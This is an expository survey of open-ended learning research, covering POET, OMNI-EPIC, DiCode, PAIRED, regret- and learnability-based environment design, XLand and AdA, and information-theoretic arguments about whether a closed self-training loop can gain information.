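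*Does the Competitive Component of Adversarial Self-Play Improve Legal Reasoning?* (2026), an early test in law, found no clear benefit from training a model against a competing adversary. On the first 18 test cases, the model trained with competition seemed about 29% better at withstanding adversarial arguments, but this advantage disappeared with more data. In blind comparisons, the competitive version won 28 and lost 29. Using a stronger adversary, updated every round to match the model, led to a 32–32 tie. These samples are too small to rule out a modest benefit, but they show no improvement like AlphaZero's, which took it past Stockfish in four hours.

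## POET: obstacle courses that evolve with the walkers

AlphaZero's opponents changed as it learned, but the board and the rules stayed the same. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) describes an algorithm that changes the environment too. POET generates obstacle courses for simulated two-legged walkers while it trains the walkers to cross them. "Open-ended" here means that the process should keep producing challenges that are new to an observer.

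A small neural network drives the four motors in each walker's hips and knees. It receives 24 readings, ten of them from sensors that measure the distance to the ground and obstacles. The walker earns points for moving forward and loses a few for tilting or for working its motors hard. If it falls, it loses 100 points and the attempt ends. To solve a course, the walker has to reach the far end with at least 230 points.

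A short list of numbers describes each course: the ranges of stump heights and gap widths, the height and number of steps, and the roughness of the ground.

### How a run proceeds

A run begins with one flat course and one untrained walker. POET then repeats three operations.

POET makes new courses from existing ones. Once a walker scores 200 on its course, POET can copy the course, change some of its settings at random, and give the new course a copy of the walker. It keeps the new course only if that walker scores between 50 and 300 on it, which rules out courses that are too hard or too easy. Among the courses that pass, it prefers those whose settings differ most from the five most similar courses so far. In the main experiments, POET kept 20 courses active and moved the oldest to an archive when it needed room.

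The second operation trains each walker on its own course. POET tests 512 slightly altered copies of the walker's network, then shifts the network's parameters toward those of the copies that scored better.

The third, transfer, moves walkers between courses. At regular intervals, POET tries the other walkers on each course, both as they are and after one training step there. If one of them does better than the course's current walker, a copy of it replaces that walker.

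### Other routes to the same courses

POET chooses its own courses, so harder courses late in a run do not prove that the curriculum helped. Wang and colleagues therefore took courses that POET had created and solved, and tried to solve them in other ways. In each comparison, the evaluation distribution is fixed and gives one course a probability of 1, whatever the learner practised on, so two ways of practising can be compared on the same test.

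In the first control, untrained walkers practised only on the target course, using POET's own training method. Five attempts at each course produced these best scores:

| Course | Best score (230 needed) |
|---|---|
| Wide gaps | 17.9 |
| Rough hillsides | 39.6 |
| High stumps | 13.6 |
| Very large downward steps | 24.0 |
| Rough ground with gaps and stumps | 19.2 |

POET's walkers had passed 230 on all five. The walkers that trained directly learned to approach a difficult obstacle and then stand still until time ran out, which avoided the penalty for falling.

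The second control was a hand-made path that started from flat ground and raised the obstacle settings in small steps until they matched the target. The walker moved on each time it scored 200. Wang and colleagues allowed it as many training steps as POET had spent on the chain of courses leading to that target. They graded 18 targets by how many of three thresholds each one exceeded: gaps of 6 units, stumps of 2.4 units and a roughness of 4.5. These are 2, 1.2 and 4.5 times the values in the standard "hardcore" version of the walking task. Walkers trained on the hand-made path often solved targets that exceeded one threshold, but failed on those that exceeded two or three. As the targets got harder, the closest courses these walkers could solve were further from the target.

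In *Enhanced POET*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020) repeated both controls with an improved version of the algorithm. They picked 15 difficult courses from the early, middle and late parts of five runs, and added a second, widely used training method. The gradual path now raised the whole landscape from flat to full height in 50 steps. Both training methods solved some of the early courses, but neither solved the late ones, with or without the path.

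These are good controls, because the learner and the target are the same and only the practice differs. But all the targets came from POET's list of successes, so POET could not fail on any of them. The budget also left out training on courses outside the target's line of descent. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET might never reach a course chosen in advance. The controls show that POET found routes the simpler methods missed, but they do not measure how efficiently it reaches such a course.

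Later work suggests that POET is not very efficient. Jiang reports that ACCEL, a method that edits courses to find ones with high regret, solved many courses of comparable difficulty with under 0.5% of POET's simulation steps. According to *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022), ACCEL also trains a single walker for all courses, whereas POET trains a specialist for each.

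### What transfer contributes

In one run, the walker on the flat course learned to move forward while kneeling, and another 3,000 iterations of training there did not change its gait. At iteration 400, a copy of it moved to a new course with small stumps, where it eventually learned to stand up and jump. At iteration 1,175, POET moved the standing walker back to the flat course. Given equal training, the standing walker scored 349 there and the kneeling one scored 309. A designer would be unlikely to plan this route, because it uses a harder course to improve performance on an easier one.

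Wang and colleagues also ran POET three times with transfer switched off. None of these runs solved a course that passed all three difficulty thresholds, while every run with transfer did.

About half of the attempts to replace a resident walker succeeded in the original runs, but this figure overstates how often skills carried over, because a newcomer needed only one lucky score. *Enhanced POET* requires a newcomer to beat the best of the resident's last five scores, both before and after a training step. This cut the replacement rate from 50% to 22%, and POET still reached the same difficulty with about 80% as much computation.

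### Counting progress without a target

The controls can assess a course only after a run has produced it. To track progress during a run, Wang and colleagues proposed counting the "accumulated number of novel environments created and solved", or ANNECS. A course counts if it is neither too easy nor too hard when tested against every walker the run has produced so far, including retired ones, and if some walker eventually solves it.

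The reasoning is that a run has stopped producing anything new once its existing walkers can handle every new course. Under the second condition, impossible courses earn no credit. Testing against retired walkers guards against the cycling that traps a rock-paper-scissors learner, because a course that only repeated an old challenge would be too easy for some earlier walker.

The original POET's count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations. The enhanced version's count was still rising at 60,000, when the runs ended after about 12 days on 750 processor cores. Its growth had slowed slightly after 30,000 iterations because walkers needed longer to master the harder courses.

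The count can rise without any walker becoming more capable overall. When Wang and colleagues tested the walkers from the first 80 courses of a run on all 80, they found no generalists. Walkers mostly failed on courses created much later than their own, and they had limited success even on earlier ones. PowerPlay's list of solved tasks was stricter in this respect because one solver had to handle every task on it.

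The count also depends on the run's own walkers and on thresholds that people chose. If the training method is poor, the count can include courses that a competent walker would find easy. Under the 2019 thresholds, a course on which an old walker scores 250 is "not too easy", although that walker may already have solved it. Every course counts equally, whether it requires a new way of walking or a small adjustment to an old one.

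### Whether the encoding limits novelty

POET did not change the walker's body, the simulated physics, the scoring formula, the filter's thresholds or the *encoding*, which is the form in which it describes a course. Some of these fixed parts prevent POET from redefining success, for example by counting a fall as one. They may also limit what it can produce.

The original encoding allows about 350 different ranges each for stump height and gap width, which gives more than 120,000 combinations before counting roughness and steps. Most of these differ too little to require a new skill, and none contains a new kind of obstacle. The preference for novelty also pushes these parameters toward their maximum values, and the encoding can't describe courses beyond them.

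*Enhanced POET* replaces the list of numbers with a small neural network that takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there. Mutations can add neurons and connections, so the terrain can grow more intricate, and in principle the network can produce any landscape. Instead of comparing those lists to tell whether two courses differ, POET now compares the walkers' rankings on each course. Suppose walkers A, B and C finish in that order on flat ground and in reverse order among stumps. POET converts the ranks to (0.5, 0, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0, 0.5), so the distance between the courses is √2, or about 1.41. A third course where the walkers finish A, B, C has a distance of 0 from the flat one, however different it looks.

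The encoding is the most likely reason the original version stopped, so the objection is correct for the original POET. The enhanced version also changed the novelty measure and the transfer rule, so the two curves alone don't show which change made the difference. But Wang and colleagues tested each of those two changes separately with the old encoding. The new novelty measure needed 82% more computation and the new transfer rule 20% less, and both led to the same variety and difficulty as before.

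A richer encoding delays the limit but doesn't remove it. The walker's body can jump only so far, so it can't cross a wide enough gap, however that gap is encoded. Wang and colleagues expect even the enhanced version to run out of new courses eventually. They attribute this to obstacle courses being a narrow domain and consider the algorithm itself arguably unbounded.

### Worlds written as code

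*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) varies far more than terrain by having a language model write each training world as a Python program, including the objects, the reward and a test for success. The model first receives descriptions of similar tasks that earlier learners mastered or failed, then proposes a new one that should be learnable and interesting. After it writes the program, a check discards the task if it seems too similar to old ones. Otherwise, a simulated wheeled robot trains on it, starting from a network that has already mastered a related task. If the robot fails, the language model can revise the task.

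In one run with training, the robots learned 16 tasks and failed 6. After they crossed one bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, the model combined the two features in a single bridge, and a robot learned to cross that too. When a robot failed on an obstacle course, the model wrote one with fewer obstacles.

Faldor and colleagues added a third condition to ANNECS, that a language model must judge the task interesting compared with those already solved. *OMNI-EPIC* scored higher on the resulting measure than versions without the archive or without the request for interesting tasks. The second comparison is partly circular, because a language model's judgments of what is interesting both guide the full system and help to score it.

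This answers the objection in principle, since Python can express any computation and a program could even define a new simulator. But Faldor and colleagues used one existing physics simulator, which they say still limits what their system can create. *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* (2026) adds that the method needs a setting where code can define the world, and that few settings outside suitable simulators allow this.

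The extra freedom also made the verifier less reliable. POET used one test of success for every course, while *OMNI-EPIC* writes a new test for each task. These tests agreed with human judges only 72.7% of the time. *OMNI-EPIC*'s language model also draws on a great deal of information from human writing, which POET did without, so the tasks it invents are weaker evidence of what a learner could generate alone.

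Two successors to POET from 2026 tested their learners on worlds that the systems had not written. *COvolve* (Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.2 to write both the worlds and the programs that act in them. As with POET, a direct attempt at the hardest world failed. The final mixture of programs solved three standard mazes every time and completed 71% of drives in an unfamiliar simulated town, compared with 62% for the latest program alone. With only two runs, that difference could be chance, and the mazes were easier than the ones *COvolve* had created. The system also needed hand-written functions to keep its worlds solvable. Sygkounas and colleagues did not average scores on the invented worlds across runs, because each run produced different worlds.

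Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026) returned fully to a fixed target in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*. Their system, DiCode, writes practice versions of Craftax, a survival game in which players gather materials, make tools and fight down through dungeons. For example, one version might start the learner with useful equipment that a later version takes away. They tested the learner on 1,024 held-out worlds from the ordinary game. It averaged 48.55 points, against 41.59 for the strongest alternative, ordinary training with no curriculum. It also defeated gnome warriors in 15% of games, which no learner trained with the other methods did.

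DiCode's learner spent a fifth of its practice on the ordinary game, and the language model was given its success rates there, so information about the target game shaped the curriculum throughout. When the researchers withheld those results and the earlier practice worlds from the language model, the average fell to 41.12, no better than ordinary training. The model's general knowledge was evidently not enough without information about what this learner could do. Mitsides and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed game engine still "bounds the scope of invention." DiCode can change how much damage a blow does but cannot create entirely new mechanics.

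## PAIRED and XLand: training worlds chosen by regret or difficulty

POET used score limits, hand-picked for that one task, to filter out courses that were too easy or too hard. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, looked for a rule that would work in any simulator. They assume that a developer knows the simulator's *free parameters*, the features of its worlds that can vary, such as the positions of walls in a maze, but not which arrangements an agent will meet in use. A program has to keep choosing values for these parameters so that an agent training in the resulting worlds also copes with unfamiliar ones.

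### Random worlds and impossible worlds

The simplest method chooses the values at random, but random worlds rarely have much structure. If 50 blocks land on random squares of a 13-by-13 room, a particular wall across the room with one gap appears about once in eight million rooms. The agent therefore spends most of its practice walking around scattered blocks and hardly ever comes across a corridor.

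Another method trains an adversary to build the worlds where the agent scores lowest. The adversary can do this by walling off the goal, which teaches the agent nothing. Sygkounas and colleagues had a world-writer and a player compete in a zero-sum game, and they needed hand-written functions to keep the worlds solvable, probably because of the same incentive.

### Regret and PAIRED's three players

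Dennis and colleagues instead look for worlds where the agent does much worse than it could. If θ is a setting of the free parameters, π is the agent's policy (its rule for acting) and U is its expected score, then

Regret(π, θ) = U(π*_θ, θ) − U(π, θ)

where π*_θ is the best policy for that world. A walled-off goal gives no regret because no policy can reach it, and neither does a world that the agent has mastered.

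The best policy is usually unknown, so the PAIRED algorithm trains a second agent, the *antagonist*, to stand in for it. The antagonist attempts the same worlds as the *protagonist*, the agent that the developer wants to train. An *adversary* builds the worlds, and its reward is the antagonist's best score over several attempts minus the protagonist's average score.

In PAIRED's mazes, an agent that reaches the goal on step M of at most T earns 1 − 0.9 · M/T. Suppose the limit is 250 steps and the protagonist fails. The adversary earns 0.91 if the antagonist needs 25 steps, but only 0.28 if it needs 200. The adversary therefore does best with the easiest maze that the protagonist can't solve, and has to build harder ones as the protagonist improves.

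### Three worlds and two policies

Suppose an agent can either walk straight toward the goal or follow the wall, and there are three possible worlds:

| World | Score, straight | Score, wall | Regret, straight | Regret, wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 100 | 70 | 0 | 30 |
| Maze | 0 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Sealed goal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst case | 0 | 0 | 60 | 30 |

The worst scores are equal because neither policy can reach the sealed goal. The average scores depend on how common each world is. If nine worlds in ten are open rooms and the rest are mazes, walking straight averages 90 and following the wall averages 69. If the two are equally common, following the wall averages 65 and walking straight averages 50. The *minimax regret* rule picks the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, which is following the wall.

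The agent can do better still by walking straight with probability one-third. Its expected regret is then 20 in both the open room and the maze. The adversary's best response is to build open rooms two-thirds of the time and mazes the rest, never sealing the goal. Neither side can now gain by changing its strategy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

Dennis and colleagues proved that if the three players reach a Nash equilibrium, and the adversary and antagonist could not gain even by changing strategy together, the protagonist minimises its worst regret over all parameter settings. They also proved that when success and failure are clearly separated, and some policy succeeds in every solvable world, a minimax regret policy does too. Choosing the policy with the highest average score can miss such a policy. In one of their examples, a policy that scores 75 in all five worlds has a lower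 average than policies that score 100 in four worlds and 0 in the fifth.

### Why the set of worlds has to be fixed

Minimax regret needs no assumed distribution because a policy's maximum regret depends only on which worlds are possible, not on how common they are. The designer still has to specify those worlds. Suppose we add a round hall where the wall-follower circles forever and scores 0, while walking straight scores 100. The wall-follower's worst regret rises from 30 to 100, so walking straight now has the lower worst regret.

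Including every conceivable world doesn't solve this problem. In the three-box example of the no-free-lunch theorem, where a program opens two boxes and must find a 1, any deterministic rule fails when only the unopened box holds a 1, so its worst-case regret is 1. Opening two boxes at random lowers the worst-case regret to 1/3, and no training can lower it further.

### When training does not reach equilibrium

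PAIRED's players are not guaranteed to reach the equilibrium in the theorem. Suppose both agents walk straight and the adversary builds only open rooms. The measured regret is zero, and no player can gain by changing alone, but the protagonist's true regret in the maze is still 60. To expose it, the adversary would have to switch to building mazes and the antagonist to following walls at the same time. Without that coordination, equilibrium guarantees only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every world, which is a weak guarantee if the antagonist performs badly.

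Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) found in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* that PAIRED worked poorly in a car-racing simulator. The adversary found simple tracks that happened to favour the antagonist, and the protagonist ended up driving badly even on simple tracks. On copies of 20 Formula One circuits, the protagonist did worse than an agent trained on random tracks.

### Results on held-out worlds

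PAIRED did better in mazes. Dennis and colleagues tested each method on human-designed layouts, with five training runs and ten attempts per run. PAIRED's agents solved a labyrinth in 40% of attempts and a harder maze in 18%. Agents trained against the score-minimising adversary solved them in 10% and 0% of attempts, and agents trained on random worlds solved neither.

They also trained a simulated one-legged hopper while an adversary applied extra forces to its joints. Once they stopped limiting the adversary's strength, the score-minimising adversary drove the hopper's reward to zero, where it stayed for the rest of training. PAIRED's adversary kept the task feasible, and its hopper coped better with changes in mass and friction.

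Jiang and colleagues found that a trained adversary may be unnecessary. *Prioritized Level Replay* generates worlds at random, estimates the agent's regret in each and keeps those with the highest estimates for repeated practice. In their "robust" version, the agent trains only on kept worlds and uses new ones only to estimate regret. They proved that this version also gives a minimax regret policy at equilibrium. After 250 million steps, it did better on held-out mazes than PAIRED had after 3 billion. On the Formula One circuits, it beat the original version while training on half as much data.

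Random generation becomes less effective as the number of possible worlds grows, so ACCEL makes small edits to worlds that already have high estimated regret. In *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, ACCEL's agents solved 53% of mazes far larger than any they had trained on, compared with 25% for robust Prioritized Level Replay. The successful agents roughly followed the left-hand wall.

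The same paper tested walkers on the type of obstacle course used in POET. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, with ten training runs per method. ALP-GMM is an earlier method that favours courses where the walker's score is changing fastest.

| Test course | Robust Prioritized Level Replay | ALP-GMM | ACCEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stumps | 4% | 7% | 44% |
| Gaps | 20% | 58% | 61% |
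| Rough ground | 23% | 13% | 73% |
| Stairs (absent from training) | 2% | 1% | 12% |
| Standard "hardcore" mixture | 21% | 20% | 65% |
| Courses past all three of POET's difficulty thresholds | 1% | 2% | 12% |

ACCEL's lead is large on every course except gaps, but its success rate on the hardest courses is 12%, far short of solving every solvable world. Its walkers also did poorly on six courses rebuilt from POET's records, all of which POET specialists had solved. Nine of the ten runs solved at least one of them at least once in 100 attempts.

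### Regret that practice cannot remove

Minimax regret can also stop an agent from learning even when the regret estimates are exact. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a game of 64 levers. The correct lever earns 1 point and any other loses 1. In some versions the agent can see which lever is correct, while in others it has to guess and the points are multiplied by ten.

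An agent that guesses at random averages −9.7 points in the hidden version, where the correct lever would earn 10, so its regret is 19.7. Practice cannot reduce this. In the visible version, regret cannot exceed 2. A program that looks for the highest regret therefore keeps choosing hidden levers, and the agent can satisfy the minimax regret rule without learning to pull the correct lever when it is visible. In the experiment, the agent trained on high-regret worlds failed at the visible version.

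Beukman and colleagues' remedy is to train on the highest-regret worlds for a while, then keep the agent's behaviour unchanged in the situations that arise there. Training continues on other worlds that the agent can tell apart from these. This method solved the visible version every time and did no worse on the hidden one. In a similar test with a simulated four-legged robot, it scored 257, while ordinary regret-based training scored −50.

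They built these experiments to cause the problem, and they acknowledge that it has not been serious on many earlier benchmarks. One reason is that existing methods don't measure regret accurately.

### What practical regret estimates measure

Prioritized Level Replay and ACCEL estimate regret in each world from the agent's own predictions of its score. One estimate averages how far results exceed those predictions, ignoring cases where they fall short. Another subtracts the prediction from the agent's highest score so far in that world.

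In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) checked both estimates on 2,500 worlds in a simulated robot-navigation task. The estimates followed the agent's success rate more closely than its regret, so agents spent much of their practice on worlds they had already mastered. The researchers suspect that agents predict their scores badly when they see only part of their surroundings.

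They propose choosing worlds by *learnability* instead:

p · (1 − p)

Here p is the agent's success rate. Learnability is 0.25 for a world the agent solves half the time, about 0.05 for one it solves 95% of the time, and zero for one it always or never solves. The method samples random worlds, tests the agent several times in each, and trains it on a mix of the most learnable worlds and new random ones.

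For testing, they generated 10,000 solvable worlds and measured each agent's success rate on the few percent where it did worst. In the single-robot task, all methods had similar average success rates over the whole set, but the learnability method did best on the hardest worlds. A version that used nearly exact regret, and knew which worlds were solvable, performed about as well. This suggests that the other regret-based methods did worse because they estimated regret poorly, rather than because regret is a bad way to choose worlds. The equilibrium theorems therefore probably explain little of the success of Prioritized Level Replay and ACCEL. Mitsides and colleagues adopted learnability for their Craftax worlds.

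*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) returns to regret with a better estimate. In its mazes, a locked door sometimes blocks the only route, so the agent first has to find a key. Mazes that require the key are rare among random ones, and the usual estimates score them low because the agent seldom does well there. The new estimate measures how far the agent's result falls below the highest score it predicted during the attempt. If its predicted score rises to 0.8 and it then gets nothing, the shortfall is about 0.8. Worlds that the agent has never solved score zero, which excludes impossible worlds but also solvable ones that are still too hard.

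Their world-builder also creates each maze while the agent explores it, so the builder gets feedback on individual sections instead of one score for the whole maze. Mead and colleagues found that the combination matched or beat replay methods in small mazes and did much better in large ones.

### XLand: filtering tasks and normalising scores

These experiments mostly varied the world and kept the goal fixed. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) extends environment design to pairs of tasks and worlds. DeepMind had already varied both on a much larger scale in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021).

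The XLand simulator generates three-dimensional landscapes containing movable objects and up to three players. A goal combines simple conditions, such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. Each episode lasts 900 time steps, and a player earns a point for every step in which its goal is met. There are more than 10^37 possible two-player games, not counting differences in landscape or opponent.

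The training program proposed tasks at random and had the agent and a player that acts randomly try each one ten times. It rejected tasks that were too easy, too hard or winnable by luck. For example, one possible setting rejects a task if the agent ever scores above 450, if it fails to beat the random player by at least 2 points in every attempt, or if the random player averages 5 or more. These thresholds changed during training. Several agents trained at once with different thresholds, and the program replaced weaker agents with copies of stronger ones, slightly altering the copied thresholds.

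Comparing agents was difficult because a good score might be 50 in one game and 800 in another, and nobody knew the best possible score in either. Stooke and colleagues divided each agent's score by the score of the best mixture of agents trained so far. An agent that scores 60 in a game where that mixture scores 80 has a normalised score of 0.75. If later agents raise the mixture's score to 120, the same agent's normalised score falls to 0.5.

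They then ranked each agent's normalised scores from worst to best and recorded every percentile from 0 to 50. One agent counted as better than another only if it was at least as good at all 51 percentiles and better at one or more. An agent that excels at 40% of games and scores nothing in the rest gets zero at every one of these percentiles, so the measure favours breadth over narrow skill.

This measure changed as new generations of agents joined the validation set that guided training, and whether a changing measure can show improvement is disputed. The researchers reported results on a fixed test set of 11,746 tasks, with the same other players throughout. They also wrote 42 tasks by hand, including hide and seek and capture the flag, and kept them out of training.

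The final agent, which had trained on 700,000 games, scored in every evaluation task that a person could solve. Meeting the goal for a single time step counts as scoring, so this does not show that the agent played every game well. Choosing tasks to suit the agent worked much better than sampling them uniformly. About 30 minutes of further training on a new task raised scores sharply, whereas training from scratch often failed completely.

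### AdA: learning a new task within minutes

DeepMind's next agent, AdA, learned new tasks without any further change to its network. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes its training in an enlarged XLand with more than 10^40 possible tasks. The new version added rules for transforming objects, so that bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube, for example, might make both disappear and a purple cube appear. When the simulator hid these rules, the agent had to discover them by experiment. AdA attempted each task several times in a row, and its memory carried over from one attempt to the next.

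The researchers tested two ways of choosing practice tasks. One, much like XLand's earlier filter, compared AdA with a player that did nothing. The other adapted Prioritized Level Replay, keeping an archive of tasks with high estimated regret. Attempts lasted 10 to 40 seconds, so the researchers averaged the regret estimates over time. They also rescaled them separately for first attempts, second attempts and so on. Only the last attempt determined whether a task entered the archive, because the researchers wanted tasks that were still difficult after AdA had had a chance to learn the rules. AdA performed much better with either method than with uniform sampling, and the chosen tasks grew more complex over time.

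AdA adapted to held-out, human-written tasks about as quickly as trained human players. In one task, it worked out the hidden rules and found a solution within minutes, then refined it on later attempts. These tasks used the same simulator and the same kinds of objects and rules as its training, so the result does not show that AdA could adapt as quickly to a different kind of world.

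## The argument that a closed training loop gains no information

The agents in PAIRED and XLand trained in simulators, which determined whether they had reached their goals. A closed training loop, such as the arithmetic program that voted on its own answers, has no such outside check. Several papers from 2026 use a theorem from information theory to argue that such a loop can never gain new information about its target. The theorem is correct, but how much it rules out depends on the target.

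### Deriving the inequality

*Mutual information* measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Its unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in one fair coin toss. If H(X) is the uncertainty about X, and H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty that remains after learning Y, then

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Suppose a friend picks one of eight cards at random, which leaves you with 3 bits of uncertainty about which card she has. If four of the cards are red and she reveals that hers is red, 2 bits remain, so the colour carried 1 bit of information about the card.

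Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, apply this to a language model that trains on its own output. Let P_t be the model's parameters in round t, and let X be the ability it is supposed to acquire. The model generates training data from P_t and random numbers, and training on these data produces P_{t+1}. The random numbers have nothing to do with X. For someone who already knows P_t, the new parameters therefore reveal nothing more about X:

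I(X; P_{t+1} | P_t) = 0

We can add up the information in the old and new parameters together in either order:

I(X; P_t) + I(X; P_{t+1} | P_t) = I(X; P_{t+1}) + I(X; P_t | P_{t+1})

The second term on the left is zero, and the last term on the right cannot be negative, so

I(X; P_{t+1}) ≤ I(X; P_t)

This is a case of the *data-processing inequality*, and it holds for any method of generating data and training on them. Li, Sun and Deng (2026) derive the same result in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*.

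### A secret password

Suppose X is a password of 20 random bits that only someone else knows. The model starts with no information about X, so by the inequality it never gains any. Its chance of guessing the password in one attempt stays at 1 in 1,048,576. It can write itself a million practice passwords, and its votes can become unanimous, which would earn the full reward in the arithmetic program, but this doesn't make its answer any more likely to be right.

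A login page that accepts or rejects guesses changes this, because its replies depend on the password. The first reply provides only about 0.00002 bits of information on average, but a model that tries passwords one by one finds the right one after an average of about 524,000 guesses.

### The best move in a known game

Suppose two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. With 21 counters, the best move is to take one, because a player who always leaves a multiple of four cannot lose. A program that knows the rules but picks its move at random takes one counter a third of the time, but after enough self-play it can find the best move every time.

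The rules determine the best move, so X is not random and its uncertainty H(X) is zero. The mutual information is therefore zero before and after training, and the inequality becomes 0 ≤ 0, which places no limit on how well the program can learn to play.

Choosing the size of the pile at random doesn't help the argument. A program whose memory contains the rules and the size of the pile already has all the information about the best move, but it still has to compute that move.

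Mutual information thus measures what someone with unlimited computing power could infer from the model's state. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, illustrate the difference with a list of n entries, one of which has a mark at a random position. The whole list gives away the position, but a learner that has inspected only b entries has, on average,

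log₂ n − ((n − b)/n) · log₂(n − b)

bits of information about it. With eight entries, that is 0.54 bits after one look, 2 bits after four, and all 3 bits after seven, since the learner can then find the mark by elimination. The list itself never changes. If it is in the learner's own memory, each look is a computation. If it is on someone else's computer, each look brings in new information, although the formula is the same.

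### The argument from Kolmogorov complexity

A related argument uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* quotes a version from Twitter. According to this version, a program that predicts the world better must be more complex, and no program can write one more complex than itself, so no program can write a better predictor than itself.

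The claim about what a program can write is nearly right. If program p writes program q, anyone who has p can get q by running it, so

K(q) ≤ K(p) + c

where c is the length of the short instruction to run p and take its output.

But better predictors don't have to be more complex. The post's author points out that a full description of a flawed predictor has to include its particular mistakes, so it can be longer than the description of an ideal one. A commenter gives the example of a ball thrown on the Moon. One program stores a hundred measured positions and draws straight lines between them, while another stores the ball's starting position, its velocity and the strength of gravity. The second program is simpler and predicts the path better.

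Kolmogorov complexity also ignores running time. AlphaZero's training program, together with its random seed and the number of training steps, completely describes the trained network. By this measure, the trained network is barely more complex than the untrained one, although it plays far better.

The argument is partly right. If someone tosses a coin and hides the result, no program can deduce that one bit of information, and neither can a cleverer program that it writes.

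### Epiplexity

AlphaZero began with a short training program and rules that fit into a few hundred bytes. Training produced tens of millions of parameters that captured a great deal about openings, tactics and the value of pieces. Under standard information theory, almost none of this was new information, because the rules and the program already determined the result. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the computation produced the information in the parameters.

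They propose a measure for learners with limited computing power. Imagine sending someone a data set X in two parts. You first send a program P that assigns probabilities to the data, and then the extra bits needed to pick out the actual data. The program has to run within a time limit T. The best program, P*, is the one that minimises the expected total length:

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The length of P* in bits is the *epiplexity* of the data, the amount of structure that a learner with that time limit can extract. The second term, calculated for P*, measures the randomness that remains. A long series of coin tosses has high randomness and almost no epiplexity, because it has no structure to learn. A string of alternating zeros and ones has little of either.

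Computation can increase both quantities. Finzi and colleagues use pseudorandom generators to prove this for randomness. Such a generator can expand a 1,000-bit seed into 2,000 bits that are almost as unpredictable as 2,000 coin tosses to any observer with limited computing time.

Their evidence for structure comes mainly from experiments. They used *elementary cellular automata*, rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. There are only 256 such rules. The researchers trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps from its starting state:

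| Rule | What the models learned | Randomness | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The whole pattern, quickly | Low | Low |
| 30 | Almost nothing | High | Low |
| 54 | More and more as training continued | Medium | High |

The three rules are equally short and take the same amount of computation, so running a program for a long time does not guarantee that it produces anything worth learning. The value of a self-made curriculum therefore depends heavily on which programs the learner runs.

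Epiplexity also depends on the learner's computing budget. In another experiment with rule 54, models with little computing power had to learn many facts about the shapes that move across the row and collide. Above a certain budget, simulating the row in stages worked better, and the measured epiplexity suddenly dropped because a short program was now enough. Similarly, a short program could play chess perfectly by searching every line of play to the end, but no computer is fast enough to do this, so AlphaZero relies on a large network instead.

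The theory is less complete than the examples suggest. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, Finzi and colleagues prove that the epiplexity of some data keeps growing with the data's size, but they prove only logarithmic growth. They think there is probably no general limit on how far the structure in a program's output can exceed the program's length, but they have not proved this.

More epiplexity does not guarantee better performance on a given task. Models trained on chess games with the final position placed before the moves absorbed more structure than models trained with the moves first. After further training, the models given the position first were better at judging which side was ahead, but no better at solving chess puzzles. Still, reordering the same data changed what the models learned, although order does not affect the total information in the standard theory.

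### What a verifier, simulator or document adds

Li and colleagues extend the inequality to a loop that receives a signal S from outside:

I(X; P_{t+1}) ≤ I(X; P_t) + I(X; S | P_t)

The extra term is the information that S carries about X beyond what the model already has. This describes the login page well. Li and colleagues also use it to explain the success of training with proof checkers and code tests, but it is less convincing there. The answer to a fixed mathematical problem is not random, so the extra term is zero, just as it was for the best move in the game with counters. If the model had to learn the rules of proof from the checker's verdicts, the checker would supply information, but only until the model had learned them. AlphaZero's program contained the rules of chess from the start, and it still had to learn almost everything about how to play well.

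Once the learner has the rules, a proof checker contributes reliable computation. A model that knows the rules of proof could in principle check its own work, but it makes mistakes, and if it trains on its own verdicts, it learns from the wrong ones too. A separate checker does not share the model's errors, so it can reject an answer that every copy of the model accepts.

| Source | Example | What it adds |
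|---|---|---|
| Login page or measuring instrument | Whether a guess is accepted | Information |
| Document | The date of a battle | Information |
| Document | A worked proof | Computation that someone else has already done |
| Proof checker or game rules | Whether a proof is valid | Reliable computation, once the learner has the rules |
| Physics simulator | How a walker falls | Computation, plus any measurements its designers built in |

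A simulator of fixed size can supply only a fixed amount of information about the real world. A learner can keep computing with the simulator long after absorbing that information, but if the designers set the simulator's friction incorrectly, further practice in it will not reveal the error.

Random numbers add no information about the target, but they are still useful. Li and colleagues describe successful training as a process in which randomness supplies varied candidates and an outside signal selects among them.

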